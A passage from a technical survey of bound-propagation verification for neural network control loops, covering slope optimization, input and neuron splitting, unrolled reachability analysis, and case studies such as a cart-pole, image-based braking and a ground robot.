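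How much this matters depends on where the ranges come from. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), which concerns networks that encode images for transmission, describes a version that needs less computation. It computes the ranges once with interval propagation and then optimizes the slopes, using one full backward pass per gradient step. In the hand-worked loop, interval propagation gives the range [−3, 2], and the best final slope, 12/17, lowers the upper bound from 1.1 to 0.6. Plain CROWN, using its own intermediate bounds, gets a tighter upper bound of 0.5 without any optimization.

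*The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes how Luna, a C++ implementation of α-CROWN, keeps track of its slopes. Luna labels each set of slopes with the node they relax and the node where the backward pass started. It optimizes the lower and upper output bounds separately, each with its own slopes. The objective contains only the output bound, but the slopes used to compute intermediate bounds still receive gradients, because they affect the intermediate bounds, which affect the relaxations and therefore the output bound.

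This indirect objective can also loosen an intermediate bound, which may make more neurons unstable. Luna therefore keeps the tightest range found so far for each neuron. If a gradient step in the hand-worked loop lowered α′ from 1 to 0.9, the upper limit of x + u would rise from 0 to 0.2, but Luna would keep using 0, which it has already proved. It would still compute the gradient as if it had used 0.2, because otherwise the slope would receive no gradient and could not recover.

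LeCates and Wu compared Luna with auto_LiRPA on 11 benchmark sets from a 2025 verification competition, giving each tool 20 gradient steps. Luna's average bounds were tighter on five sets, equal on four and slightly looser on two. On *cersyve*, a set of neural certificates for control systems with two to six inputs, the average bound width was 4.27 for Luna and 4.38 for auto_LiRPA. On a set of networks that approximate a controller, the widths were 43.44 and 48.53 respectively. Both tools use the same relaxations, so the differences come from implementation choices such as how they store slopes and whether they keep earlier ranges.

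### What the slopes cost in an unrolled loop

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) calculate in *Beta-CROWN* that, for a network with L layers of d neurons, the number of slopes to optimize grows in proportion to L²d². Each neuron whose range the verifier needs has a lower and an upper bound, and each bound has its own slope for every unstable neuron in the earlier layers. To keep the number manageable, they let all neurons in a layer share the slopes used to compute their ranges, which reduces the growth to L²d.

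Unrolling the loop multiplies L by the number of time steps. If the controller and the dynamics network each have two hidden layers of 16 neurons, and every neuron is unstable, one time step needs 3,072 slopes for the intermediate bounds. Ten steps have 40 hidden layers and need 399,360 slopes, 130 times as many. Sharing slopes within layers reduces these counts to 192 and 24,960. Step-by-step analysis needs at most one step's slopes at a time.

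Memory is not a problem for networks this small. But with 256 neurons per layer, ten unrolled steps need about 102 million slopes without sharing, or roughly 400 megabytes in single precision. The verifier must also store the intermediate results of the backward passes to compute gradients. If it splits the initial set and optimizes many boxes at once, each box needs its own copy of all this.

Sharing slopes within a layer does not loosen the bounds in the hand-worked loop, because each layer has only one neuron. The intermediate and final bounds can still have different slopes, so the upper bound of 0 can still be reached. In larger networks, sharing can loosen the bounds, because two neurons in the same layer may depend on an earlier neuron with opposite signs or in different proportions.

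The same optimization works for other nonlinear nodes whose relaxations have free parameters. For a product, for example, the verifier can optimize the weights it uses to average McCormick's two lower bounds or two upper bounds.

### Splitting the initial box

Input splitting leaves the graph as it is and reduces the set of states it has to cover. For a property of the form F(x) > 0, Li and colleagues give this branch-and-bound algorithm:

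1. Put the initial box on a stack.
2. Take a batch of boxes off the stack and compute a lower bound on F for each.
3. Discard every box whose bound is positive, since F(x) > 0 holds throughout it.
4. Cut each remaining box in half and put both halves on the stack.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the stack is empty, which proves the property.

The boxes are independent, so a graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of them at once. The verifier also searches for counterexamples as it computes these bounds. If time runs out before it finds a proof or a counterexample, the result is inconclusive.

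The algorithm needs a rule for choosing which state variable to cut. The simplest is to halve the longest edge of the box. This ignores how much each variable affects F, and it depends on the units, since a position in centimetres has a range numerically a hundred times as wide as the same position in metres. A second rule uses the linear bound F(x) ≥ a·x + b that the backward pass has already computed. It cuts the variable with the largest |aᵢ| × width, which is how much the bound varies across the box in that direction. If position has a range of width 4 and a coefficient of 0.1, and speed has a range of width 1 and a coefficient of 2, the first rule cuts position and the second cuts speed.

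Li and colleagues often prefer the second rule but note that it does not guarantee an improvement. The size of a coefficient measures how steep the bound is, not how far it lies from the function. For instance, with α′ = 0 and α = 8/11, the hand-worked loop has the constant upper bound 1/3. Its coefficient is 0, so the rule would give x the lowest possible score, even though splitting the range of x at 0 would remove the entire error.

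### When a split makes the bound worse

Bisecting the initial box of the hand-worked loop, with CROWN's usual slope rule, raises the upper bound at first. The cut is at 0.5. In the right half, from 0.5 to 2, the controller's neuron is always on, and the bounds are exact. In the left half, from −1 to 0.5, the range now extends further below zero than above it, so the rule switches the lower line's slope from 1 to 0. The bound then no longer includes the controller's push. The neuron in the dynamics network has an input range of −1 to 0.5 and becomes unstable again, and the final bound is

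next x ≤ (7/6)x + 1/6,

which reaches 0.75 at x = 0.5. Before the split, the upper bound was 0.5.

A second cut, at −0.25, helps. States from −1 to −0.25 do not move, and the bounds there are exact. On the box from −0.25 to 0.5 the rule picks slope 1 again, and the upper bound falls to 0.125. This box is a quarter of the size of the original one and has the same proportions, so the pattern repeats:

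| Number of cuts | Box that contains 0 | Slope | Upper bound on next x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [−1, 2] | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | [−1, 0.5] | 0 | 0.75 |
| 2 | [−0.25, 0.5] | 1 | 0.125 |
| 3 | [−0.25, 0.125] | 0 | 0.1875 |
| 4 | [−0.0625, 0.125] | 1 | 0.03125 |

The algorithm has to bound five boxes to prove that the next state stays below 0.2, and it needs six cuts and 13 boxes to prove that it stays below 0.01. It can never prove the exact limit of 0 by cutting at midpoints, because no midpoint falls on 0. A single cut at 0 would be enough, since the controller's neuron is always off in one part and always on in the other.

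The verifier can avoid the looser bound after the first split in two ways. It can keep the parent's bound, because any bound that holds on a box also holds on both halves. The left half then has an upper bound of 0.5 instead of 0.75, and no split can make the result worse. The verifier can instead choose better slopes. Optimizing them gives the left half the exact upper bound of 0, while keeping the parent's slope of 1 gives 0.5, the same as before.

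*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) proves a related result for plants given by equations. The paper encloses a nonlinear function between two linear ones. If the function's domain is split in two, the slopes are kept and the constant terms are recomputed, the two new enclosures together fit inside the old one, and they are strictly smaller if any constant term has changed. The theorem covers one function at a time, but in a whole graph a change in one range can affect many later relaxations, so keeping the parent's bound is the simpler safeguard.

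The parent's linear bound can also make a split unnecessary. On the original box, CROWN proved that next x ≤ −0.5x. This bound proves that the next state stays below 0.2 for every x above −0.4, so the verifier can shrink the box to [−1, −0.4]. There the controller's neuron is off and the bounds are exact, which completes the proof without a split. *Clip and Verify*, by the α,β-CROWN team at UIUC, builds on this idea and also tightens the bounds at any layer. Its example is a quadrotor that has to stabilize itself.

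Cuts also need not be parallel to the axes. A neuron in the first layer of a controller switches on along a hyperplane, which usually runs at an angle to the axes if the neuron reads several state variables. Halving the box along one axis then cannot make the neuron stable in both parts, but cutting along the hyperplane does. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) splits the input along arbitrary hyperplanes. The resulting parts are no longer boxes, so concretizing a linear bound over them takes more than choosing the upper or lower limit of each variable.

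### The number of boxes

Dividing each of n state variables into p equal parts gives pⁿ boxes. With ten parts per variable, there are 100 boxes for two variables, a million for six and a trillion for twelve. If a graphics processor can bound 20,000 boxes at once, six variables take 50 batches and twelve take 50 million.

Branch and bound usually needs far fewer boxes than a uniform grid because it only cuts boxes that it could not verify. In the hand-worked loop, all the cuts after the first are near 0, and the rest of the range needs no further work. After six cuts, the algorithm has only seven boxes, while a uniform grid as fine as the smallest of them would have 64. The number of boxes still grows exponentially when a difficult region extends along many dimensions, for example when the states closest to being unsafe form a surface through the whole box.

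### Splitting neurons instead

An image classifier has thousands of inputs, so splitting the range of each one is impractical. Verifiers for these networks usually split neurons instead. One case assumes that the neuron's input is at least 0, and the other assumes that it is negative. The ReLU is linear in both cases and needs no relaxation. If the network has N unstable ReLUs, splitting all of them takes at most 2ᴺ cases, whatever the input dimension.

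Plain CROWN uses a split's assumption about a neuron's sign only to relax that neuron. In the hand-worked loop, the input of the controller's neuron is x, so splitting the neuron is the same as cutting the box at 0, which should be ideal. In the case x ≥ 0, the ReLU equals x and the next state is −0.5x. But CROWN still maximizes this over the whole box from −1 to 2 and gets 0.5 at x = −1, a state that the case excludes, so the split doesn't improve the bound. In the case x < 0, the control input is 0. CROWN then gives the neuron in the dynamics network a range of −1 to 2, and the upper bound on the next state is 3, which is much worse than without the split.

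β-CROWN brings the assumption back into the bound with a multiplier β, which can be any number from 0 upwards. In the case x ≥ 0, the term βx is never negative, so adding it to an upper bound keeps the bound valid:

next x ≤ −0.5x + βx.

With β = 0.5, the right side is 0 for every x, and the bound is exact. In the case x < 0, the verifier adds −βx instead. It first adds this term to the intermediate bound, where a multiplier of 1 proves that x + u is at most 0, so the neuron is inactive. This leaves next x = x, and a second multiplier of 1 gives the exact upper bound, 0. For lower bounds, the verifier subtracts the corresponding terms.

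Wang and colleagues prove that this works at any layer. During the backward pass, the algorithm adds the multiplier β to the coefficient of the split neuron's input and continues towards the input as usual. Setting β to 0 recovers the CROWN bound. A badly chosen β loosens the bound but keeps it valid, so the verifier can optimize α and β together by gradient steps and stop at any time. If the intermediate bounds are fixed and α and β are optimal, the resulting bound equals that of a linear program that includes the split assumptions.

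The multipliers also help detect cases that cannot occur. In the loop, the controller's neuron is off only if x is negative. The input of the neuron in the dynamics network is then x itself, so that neuron must be off too. Plain CROWN does not detect that the case "controller off, dynamics neuron on" is empty, and bounds its next state by 1.5x ≤ 3. *Fast and Complete* occasionally had to call a linear programming solver because of such cases, since without it the verifier might split every neuron and still not reach an answer. In β-CROWN, when the assumptions contradict each other, the bound can improve without limit as the multipliers grow, which shows that the case is empty.

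Wang and colleagues report that, on a standard set of 100 properties of an image classifier, the method of *Fast and Complete* took an average of 695 seconds and β-CROWN took 226, with both using the same rule for choosing neurons. The first method reached the one-hour limit on 17 per cent of the properties, and β-CROWN on 6 per cent. On a deeper network, β-CROWN reduced the average time from 106 seconds to 6.

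Verifiers for low-dimensional control problems usually still split the input. A closed loop may have only two to six state variables but dozens or hundreds of neurons. Each unrolled time step adds more neurons, but it adds input dimensions only if there are disturbances. One cut through the initial box narrows the ranges of many nodes at once, including any sines and products in the plant, whereas splitting a neuron makes only that node exact. Each half is also a box, so plain CROWN can bound the graph over it without multipliers or gradient steps.

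This advantage shrinks for loops with more state variables. Neuron splitting is then worth trying, and a verifier can combine it with splits of other nodes, as Akinwande and colleagues do for plants given by equations.

### What α,β-CROWN does now

For control problems, Li and colleagues describe a typical run of α,β-CROWN. It first searches for a counterexample by gradient descent from a large batch of starting points. If it finds none, it bounds the whole box once without splitting. If that is inconclusive, it starts input branch and bound and keeps searching for counterexamples in the smaller boxes. They list slope optimization and neuron splitting as additional tools for bounds that remain loose.

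The verifier's winning entry in the 2026 neural network verification competition used more of these tools. According to the team's description in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the verifier optimizes intermediate and final bounds jointly with α-CROWN, handles the splits with β-CROWN, and uses GenBaB and cutting planes. For smaller networks, it can also pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver, using intermediate bounds from α-CROWN.

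The settings vary with the interface and the problem. MathWorks, the company behind MATLAB, documents an interface to α,β-CROWN. By default, the interface first tries to compute a bound without splitting, processes 64 subproblems at a time, and stops optimizing after ten iterations without improvement. It starts saving the best bounds only halfway through the optimization, because the early ones are rarely worth keeping.

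For ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance benchmark with five inputs, the verifier's developers provide a different configuration, which MathWorks also reproduces. It skips the initial attempt to verify without splitting, turns on input splitting, bounds 1,000 boxes at a time with plain CROWN, and chooses cuts by the "naive" rule, the tutorial's name for halving the longest edge. α-CROWN appears in this configuration only as an "enhanced" bounding method. With five inputs, the problem is about the size of many closed loops, and the developers chose to bound many boxes with little computation each rather than a few boxes tightly.

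## Unrolling tested: a learned cart-pole model and an image-driven loop

Optimized slopes and input splitting tighten the bounds on a single step. A verifier can also unroll the loop when bounding several steps. In the hand-worked loop, however, unrolling with CROWN's usual slopes gives the same upper bounds for the first three steps as step-by-step analysis.

This is because the loop has only one state variable. When the backward pass from step 2 reaches the state after step 1, its expression is one coefficient times that state, plus a constant. The extreme values of this expression depend only on the state's upper and lower limits, and a box records both. With two state variables, such as position and speed, the expression has a coefficient for each, so its extremes depend on which positions and speeds occur together, and a box does not record that.

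Unrolling takes little code. A second module calls the closed-loop module repeatedly:

```python
class Unrolled(nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, loop, steps):
        super().__init__()
        self.loop, self.steps = loop, steps

    def forward(self, x):
        for _ in range(self.steps):
            x = self.loop(x)
        return x
```

The copies share their weights, but each has its own nodes in the graph, with their own input ranges and relaxations.

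### A cart-pole with a learned model

Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab (2022), in *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems*, compared the two analyses on a cart-pole, a cart that moves back and forth to balance a pole. The cart weighs 0.25 kg, and the pole weighs 0.1 kg and is 0.4 m long. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular speed. One time step of 0.05 seconds is

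next x = Ax + Bu + f(x, u) + w, with u = π(x).

The matrices A and B come from linearizing the cart-pole equations at the origin. The network f has 5 inputs, 50 tanh neurons and 4 outputs, and learns the dynamics that the linear part leaves out. The controller π has 4 inputs, 100 ReLUs and one output. Chen and colleagues trained it to imitate a model predictive controller, which solves an optimization problem at every step. The disturbance w can take a new value at each step, up to 0.05 in each coordinate. The graph has the same three paths as a residual next-state model, except that Ax replaces the identity path.

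Chen and colleagues used backward propagation to bound three steps, starting from a set of states in which the pole leans by 15 to 18 degrees. The unrolled boxes were tighter than the step-by-step ones but took 2.22 seconds to compute instead of 1.01. The team stopped at three steps because both analyses were too loose after that.

Some of that growth is real, because even the exact reachable set widens quickly. The initial angles span 0.05 radians, and the disturbance can shift the angle by 0.05 radians in either direction at every step. Over three steps, the disturbances also add 12 inputs to the 4 of the initial state, which makes input splitting much less attractive.

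In the other test, a single ReLU network with layers of 4, 100, 100 and 4 units learned the closed loop, plant and controller together. It had no skip connections or disturbance. The verifier solved linear programs that included both lower bounds on each unstable ReLU. The step-by-step boxes became far too loose within 8 steps, while the unrolled analysis gave useful bounds for 30 steps, or 1.5 seconds of motion. Analyzing 8 steps took 161.3 seconds unrolled and 3.1 seconds step by step.

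Chen and colleagues attribute the joint test's shorter horizon to the weaker relaxation that backward propagation uses. That is plausible, but the two tests also differ in their networks, initial sets and disturbances, so comparing them does not reveal how much the relaxation matters.

The horizons and times are now mainly of historical interest. The tests ran on a desktop processor, without slope optimization or splitting. With optimized slopes, a verifier can now get bounds of that quality without a linear programming solver.

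### When unrolling is never looser

The more lasting result is a theorem. Chen and colleagues prove that unrolled analysis is at least as tight as step-by-step analysis for every verifier they call separable. Such a verifier describes each operation by a constraint on its inputs and output, and finds a bound by minimizing over all values that satisfy these constraints. No constraint may link operations in different layers. For an unstable ReLU with input z, there are three common choices:

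- The exact ReLU, which a mixed-integer program represents with a variable that is either 0 or 1.
- The triangle used by linear programs, which combines both lower lines, 0 and z, with CROWN's upper line.
- CROWN's pair of lines, with αz as the only lower line.

Backward propagation qualifies even though it never calls an optimizer. Its layer-by-layer substitutions, starting from the output, minimize a linear function under CROWN's constraints, so its result is the minimum of a separable problem. Cutting planes that combine neurons from different layers do not qualify.

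The proof can be illustrated with two steps and two state variables. The unrolled problem has one set of values for all the nodes, from the initial state to the state after step 2. Step-by-step analysis first finds the four sides of a box around the state after step 1, then lets the second step start from any state in that box. Written as a single problem, this needs five sets of values, one for the second step and four for the first step (one for each side of the box). Each of these four only has to reach at least as far in its direction as the state from which the second step starts.

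Copying the first-step values of any solution of the unrolled problem into all four sets satisfies every constraint of the step-by-step problem and gives the same final state. The step-by-step problem therefore allows every solution of the unrolled problem and possibly more, so its minimum cannot be higher. The argument also holds with disturbances and skip connections.

The underlying lemma applies to any node that a verifier replaces with a box, including the control input as well as the state between two steps. If the verifier is separable and puts the same constraints on every operation, bounding the controller first and then the dynamics network can never give tighter bounds than bounding the joined graph. In the hand-worked loop, bounding the two separately gave [−4, 3], while bounding the joined graph gave [−1, 0.5].

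### Why forward propagation is an exception

A case in which unrolling made the bounds worse led Chen and colleagues to the theorem. They trained a ReLU network to predict the next state of a Rayleigh–Duffing oscillator, a vibrating system with two state variables, no controller and no disturbance. Unrolling tightened the boxes with backward propagation, but with forward propagation it loosened them after only two steps. The researchers could not find a separable optimization problem that forward propagation solves.

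The hand-worked loop shows how this can happen. Call the initial state x₀ and the next two states x₁ and x₂. Forward propagation over one step gives

−1 ≤ x₁ ≤ −0.5x₀,

so x₁ lies between −1 and 0.5. On that range, the controller neuron's upper line is (x₁ + 1)/3, and the dynamics network's neuron adds at least 0. The lower bound on the second step is therefore

x₂ ≥ x₁ − 1.5·(x₁ + 1)/3.

Step-by-step analysis treats x₁ as a new variable, so the right side simplifies to 0.5x₁ − 0.5. Its minimum of −1 is exact. Unrolled forward propagation represents x₁ only by the two lines that enclose it. It uses the lower line, −1, where x₁ appears with a positive sign, and the upper line, −0.5x₀, where x₁ enters through the controller. This gives −1.5 + 0.25x₀, which falls to −1.75 at x₀ = −1. At that point, the calculation uses both −1 and 0.5 as the value of x₁.

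Restarting from a box has an advantage in the forward mode because it makes each state variable a single quantity again, so its coefficients can cancel. The backward mode doesn't need the restart. It adds the coefficients of x₁ before substituting for x₁, so it gets −1 whether or not the loop is unrolled.

### When ranges and slopes differ

The proof uses the same constraints for each operation in both analyses, but real verifiers usually don't. The constraint on a neuron depends on its input range, and unrolled analysis tends to find narrower ranges from the second step on.

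With linear programs, a narrower range cannot loosen the bound, because it gives a smaller triangle inside the larger one and so can only remove solutions from the unrolled problem. The same holds for CROWN if the slope α of every unstable neuron is fixed, for example at 0, because narrowing the range then leaves the lower line unchanged and lowers the upper line over the new range.

This argument fails under CROWN's usual rule, because a slightly narrower range can switch α from 1 to 0. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, show how much such a switch can change the bound, using a single neuron, y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, for x between −1 and 1. At w = 0, the lower bound on y is 1. For any small positive w, the rule switches to α = 1 and the lower bound drops to w. They were concerned that such jumps disrupt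 training, but the jumps can also make unrolled analysis looser than step-by-step analysis.

A loop with two state variables, p and q, is enough for a counterexample. The plant is linear and the controller has one neuron:

- The controller is u = ReLU(p + q + 1).
- The next p is p + q + 1 − u.
- The next q is u.

Let p start between −9 and 3, and q at 0. The neuron's input z = p + q + 1 then lies between −8 and 4, so the rule sets α to 0. After one step, both analyses place p between −8 and 4 and q between 0 and 4. They differ at the second step:

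| Analysis | Range of z in step 2 | Slope α | Upper bound on p after step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | [−7, 9] | 1 | 0 |
| Unrolled | [−7, 5] | 0 | 5 |

The true upper limit is 0, because z − ReLU(z) is never positive. Unrolled analysis finds the narrower range for z, because the control input cancels when the analysis adds p and q. But this range extends further below zero than above it, so the rule switches α to 0. The upper bound on z − ReLU(z) is then z, which can be as large as 5.

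So the theorem does not guarantee that unrolling helps plain CROWN with its default slopes. It does not strictly cover the cart-pole model's tanh neurons either, because the lines bounding a tanh also move when the range changes. Unrolling still gave tighter bounds in the cart-pole test.

In principle, optimizing the slopes restores the guarantee, because the theorem holds for linear programs and CROWN with ideal slopes matches a linear program with the same ranges. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2024) states that α-CROWN can reach the limit of methods that tighten each range by linear programming. In the two-variable loop, raising α to 1 lowers the unrolled bound from 5 to 0. In practice, a verifier takes a limited number of gradient steps, and a longer chain has more slopes to tune, so the verifier may stop before it finds the best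 ones.

A simple safeguard is to run both analyses and keep the tighter limit for each state variable, which is sound because both boxes contain every reachable state. For the cart-pole model, this would have added about a second. The verifier that Akinwande and colleagues built for plants given by equations avoids the mismatch in ranges by running a step-by-step pass first and basing the unrolled pass's relaxations on the resulting ranges.

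### Shapes other than boxes

Step-by-step analysis loses information because a box limits each state variable separately. Adding limits on combinations of variables, such as position plus speed, recovers some of it. In the proof, each additional limit further restricts the state after step 1, which removes solutions that only the step-by-step problem allowed. Chen and colleagues tested this on the oscillator with linear programs, and the gap between the two analyses shrank when they enclosed each set with eight lines instead of the four sides of a box.

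For the plant that rotates every state by 45 degrees, eight lines remove the error. Four are the sides of an upright square and four run diagonally. Turning the square by 45 degrees makes its sides diagonal, so the enclosure fits exactly at every step. The directions have to suit the loop, since these eight would not fit if the plant rotated by 30 degrees.

More directions also require more computation, because each face needs its own backward pass or linear program. A box in n dimensions has 2n faces. Limiting the sum and difference of every pair of variables as well brings the total to 2n², which is 32 for the cart-pole and 288 for a system with twelve state variables. The next step also starts from a polytope, a shape with flat faces at arbitrary angles, and concretizing a linear bound over a polytope takes another linear program.

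Entesari and Fazlyab distinguish between error caused by a badly fitting shape and error caused by the bounding method. To reduce the first, they choose new directions for the polytope's faces at every step, based on the singular value decomposition of the network's weight matrices and the shape of its activation functions. They then compute each face on the unrolled loop, starting from the initial box. Because the polytopes describe the reachable sets but never serve as starting sets, they avoid the linear programs and can split the initial box.

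### Putting a camera in the loop

Many controllers take camera images as input instead of the state. They are hard to verify because no formula describes all the images a camera might record from a given position, since the images also depend on the weather, the light and everything else in view. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2025) follows an earlier method by Katz and colleagues that replaces the camera with a generator, a neural network trained to produce images. The generator's inputs are the state and a few latent variables, which are numbers that represent everything else that affects the image.

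Connecting the generator to the controller gives one network that maps the state and the latent variables to a control input. Both of the paper's case studies use equations for the plant rather than learned models. The graph still has the structure of a joined loop, since the state enters the plant equations both directly and through the image and the controller.

The earlier method divides the state space into a grid of cells. For each cell, it computes a range of control inputs, applies the plant equations to that range, and marks every cell that the result touches. The next step starts from all the marked cells. Cai and colleagues identify two sources of error:

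- One-step error arises within a control period, because the method bounds the control input separately from the state and encloses the next states in a rectangle.
- Multi-step error arises between periods, because the method rounds each result outward to whole cells.

To reduce the one-step error, they add the plant to the graph, which they call composition. To reduce the multi-step error, they unroll two or three control periods and round only at the end. They still have to compute the sets at the periods in between, since a vehicle could pass through an unsafe state during one of them.

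### Taxiing: a failure with the tangent

The first system steers an aircraft along a taxiway at 5 metres per second. Its state is the distance from the centre line and the heading error. The generator and the image-reading network together have eight fully connected ReLU layers and two latent variables between −0.8 and 0.8. The images are greyscale and only 8 by 16 pixels. The grid has 128 by 128 cells.

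Cai and colleagues first gave the composed graph to α,β-CROWN, which failed. The plant equations contain the tangent of the steering angle, which becomes infinite at 90 degrees. The verifier supports the tangent, but its initial range for the steering angle was loose enough to include 90 degrees, so the bounds on the next heading became infinite. The actual angles never reach 90 degrees, but the verifier had to bound the tangent before it could tighten the range.

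The taxiing study used the verifier nnenum instead, which computes the exact set of outputs of a ReLU network and tracks how they depend on the inputs. For the sine and tangent in the plant, the study used linear approximations with an added error term. Its results therefore test composition and unrolling, but not linear bound propagation.

Starting from a single cell, the earlier method marked 18 cells after one control period, and composition marked 13. After two periods, the earlier method marked 55 cells, composition alone 40, and composition with two-step unrolling 25. Starting from a region within 10 metres of the centre line and 10 degrees of the correct heading, all three methods proved that the aircraft converges towards the centre. The final set had 661 cells with the earlier method, 383 with composition alone, and 240 with composition and two-step unrolling.

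Whether a proof succeeds can depend on how tight the sets are. The longer 2024 version of the paper describes two harder variants, where the goal is to prove that the aircraft stays on the taxiway. With cells twice as wide and twice as high, only two-step unrolling proved this. With a less thoroughly trained controller, composition was enough, but the earlier method failed.

### Emergency braking: three unrolled steps

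The second system brakes a car as it approaches a stopped vehicle. The state is the distance to that vehicle and the car's speed, and the plant equations are linear, so α,β-CROWN could bound the composed graph. Cai and colleagues verified two versions:

| | Convolutional version | Transformer version |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 32 × 32, greyscale | 32 × 32, colour |
| Convolutional layers | 8 | 22 |
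| Self-attention layers | None | 2 |
| Latent variables | 4 | 4 |

The grid has 100 by 100 cells, each covering 0.6 metres and 0.3 metres per second. For each cell, simulations first gave the smallest block of cells that could contain the result. The verifier then tried to prove that the result stays inside the block, and the block was enlarged until the proof succeeded. Once the successors of every cell were known, a backward search from the collision states found the safe cells, which are those from which no chain of successors leads to a collision.

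With the convolutional version running at 20 control periods per second, simulations found 3,463 cells from which the car can crash. Of the remaining 6,537 cells, analysing one step at a time proved none safe, not even those where the car is 60 metres away and almost stationary. Unrolling two steps proved 384 cells safe, and unrolling three proved 2,669.

Cai and colleagues attribute this to the rounding. In one 0.05-second period, the state moves so little that its range still overlaps the cell where it started. Under the plant equations, the car has to brake at 6 metres per second squared or more to leave a row of cells 0.3 metres per second high within one period. If it brakes less, rounding restores the row's highest speed after every period, so the analysis always includes a car that keeps its speed and moves one cell closer each time. With two periods between roundings, 3 metres per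 second squared is enough.

The authors therefore tried running the controller less often. This made braking slightly worse. The number of cells with simulated crashes rose by 1.7 per cent at 10 periods per second and 4.4 per cent at 5. But it made verification much easier, and at 5 periods per second only 3.5 per cent of cells remained undecided, compared with 38.7 per cent at 20. Sorted by the time between roundings, the results form a clear pattern:

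| Time between roundings | Control periods per second × unrolled steps | Cells proved safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 20 × 1 | 0 |
| 0.10 s | 20 × 2 | 384 |
| 0.10 s | 10 × 1 | 390 |
| 0.15 s | 20 × 3 | 2,669 |
| 0.20 s | 10 × 2 | 2,892 |
| 0.20 s | 5 × 1 | 2,859 |
| 0.30 s | 10 × 3 | 5,739 |
| 0.40 s | 5 × 2 | 5,883 |
| 0.60 s | 5 × 3 | 6,035 |

Settings with the same time between roundings had almost the same number of cells proved safe, whether that time came from unrolling or from a slower controller. This suggests that rounding caused most of the error in this system and that the linear bounds added little over two steps. The transformer version behaved almost identically. At 10 periods per second, 390 cells were proved safe with one step, 2,890 with two and 5,707 with three.

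### What the extra steps cost

Verifying the convolutional version at 10 periods per second took about 125 GPU-hours with one step, 169 with two and 374 with three. For the transformer version, the time rose from 2,631 to 3,609 hours, or about 22 minutes per cell for three steps. For taxiing, where nnenum computed exact sets, it rose from 51 hours with one step to 3,955 with two. These totals are rough because they combine machines of different speeds. Still, adding a second step made the exact method take 77 times as long, compared with at most 1.4 times for linear bounds.

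Even so, Cai and colleagues found it impractical to unroll more than three steps of the braking system. Each step adds another copy of the generator, controller and plant. It also adds four latent variables, because the scene may change between images. The grid is also an obstacle because it needs 10,000 cells for only two state variables.

The proofs also guarantee nothing about images from a real camera. They cover only images that the generator can produce, and in the braking system only a tiny fraction of those. The generator draws its four latent variables from a standard normal distribution, but the verification restricts each to between −0.01 and 0.01. Only about four in a billion draws meet all four restrictions. For each distance, the proofs therefore cover little more than one typical image and its closest variations.

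## A ground robot over 52 steps: partition everything or refine where needed

Cai and colleagues could unroll their braking system for only three steps, but a robot that drives around obstacles needs many more. *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober and How, 2024) verifies a ground robot over 52 steps. The robot's plant model consists of equations rather than a neural network, but auto_LiRPA still bounds the plant and controller as one graph, using CROWN. The case is useful because Rober and How ran partitioning, unrolling and two mixed methods on the same graph and desktop computer.

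The robot's state is its position (x, y) and its heading ψ. It moves at a constant speed of 1, and the controller sets the turning rate ω. One time step of 0.2 is

- next x = x + 0.2·cos ψ
- next y = y + 0.2·sin ψ
- next ψ = ψ + 0.2·ω, with ω = π(x, y, ψ).

The controller has three hidden layers of 40, 20 and 10 ReLUs. Rober and How trained it to imitate a model predictive controller that drives the robot to the origin around two circular obstacles. One is centred at (−6, −0.5) with radius 2.2, and the other is centred at (−1.25, 1.75) with radius 1.6. The verifier has to prove that the robot stays outside both circles at all 52 steps.

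### Why one-step boxes keep growing

Step-by-step analysis works poorly for this plant. Within one step, the control input changes only the heading, so it cannot offset any term in the position equations. A box also treats position and heading as independent. The computed range of x therefore widens at every step by 0.2 times the width of the computed range of cos ψ, even where the controller steers different starting positions towards the same point. If the heading range stayed at 0.1 radians, the box could widen by 0.02 per step, or about 1 over the 52 steps.

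Unrolling two or more steps puts the steering and its effect on position into the same graph. The heading at the second step depends on the position at the first, so the coefficients of that position can partly cancel.

Partitioning also helps because the boxes of different pieces can come to overlap, so their union can shrink. The box of each piece still never narrows, so the union can't become smaller than a single piece.

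### Four ways to cover 52 steps

Rober and How partitioned the initial set into a uniform grid. The proof needed 6 × 6 × 18 = 648 pieces. With 52 steps for each piece, this required 33,696 one-step bounds, which took 540 seconds and all 32 GB of the computer's memory. These figures don't include the trial and error Rober and How used to find the grid.

Full unrolling bounds every step directly from the initial set. Its sets were as tight as those from partitioning, but the program ran out of memory after computing 40 sets in 390 seconds. Rober and How estimate that all 52 sets would have taken 864 seconds. Their estimate is consistent with the time per set growing with the square of the number of unrolled steps, in which case the first 40 sets would take 46 per cent of the total time.

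The third method computes unrolled bounds on a fixed schedule, an idea from *OVERT* (2021), a verifier that encodes the loop as a mixed-integer program. OVERT computes one-step boxes and, at scheduled times, an unrolled bound that starts from the previous scheduled set. For example, a schedule of 5, 10 and 5 steps gives unrolled sets at steps 5, 15 and 20. OVERT uses the one-step boxes in between as the ranges over which it approximates the plant's nonlinear functions. Rober and How scheduled an unrolled set every 10 steps. Their run took 9.7 seconds but did not prove the robot safe, because two boxes near the end overlapped an obstacle.

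Their own method, Constraint-Aware Refinement for Verification (CARV), also unrolls at most 10 steps at a time, but only after a box touches an obstacle. It proved the robot safe in 9.3 seconds.

Rober and How also tested the four methods on a double integrator over 30 steps of 0.2 seconds. Its controller has layers of 30, 20 and 10 ReLUs and must keep the position above 0 and the velocity above −1.

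| Method | Double integrator, 30 steps | Ground robot, 52 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform partitioning | 20.8 s | 540 s |
| Full unrolling | 29.4 s | Out of memory |
| Fixed schedule | 1.8 s, not proved | 9.7 s, not proved |
| CARV | 3.1 s | 9.3 s |

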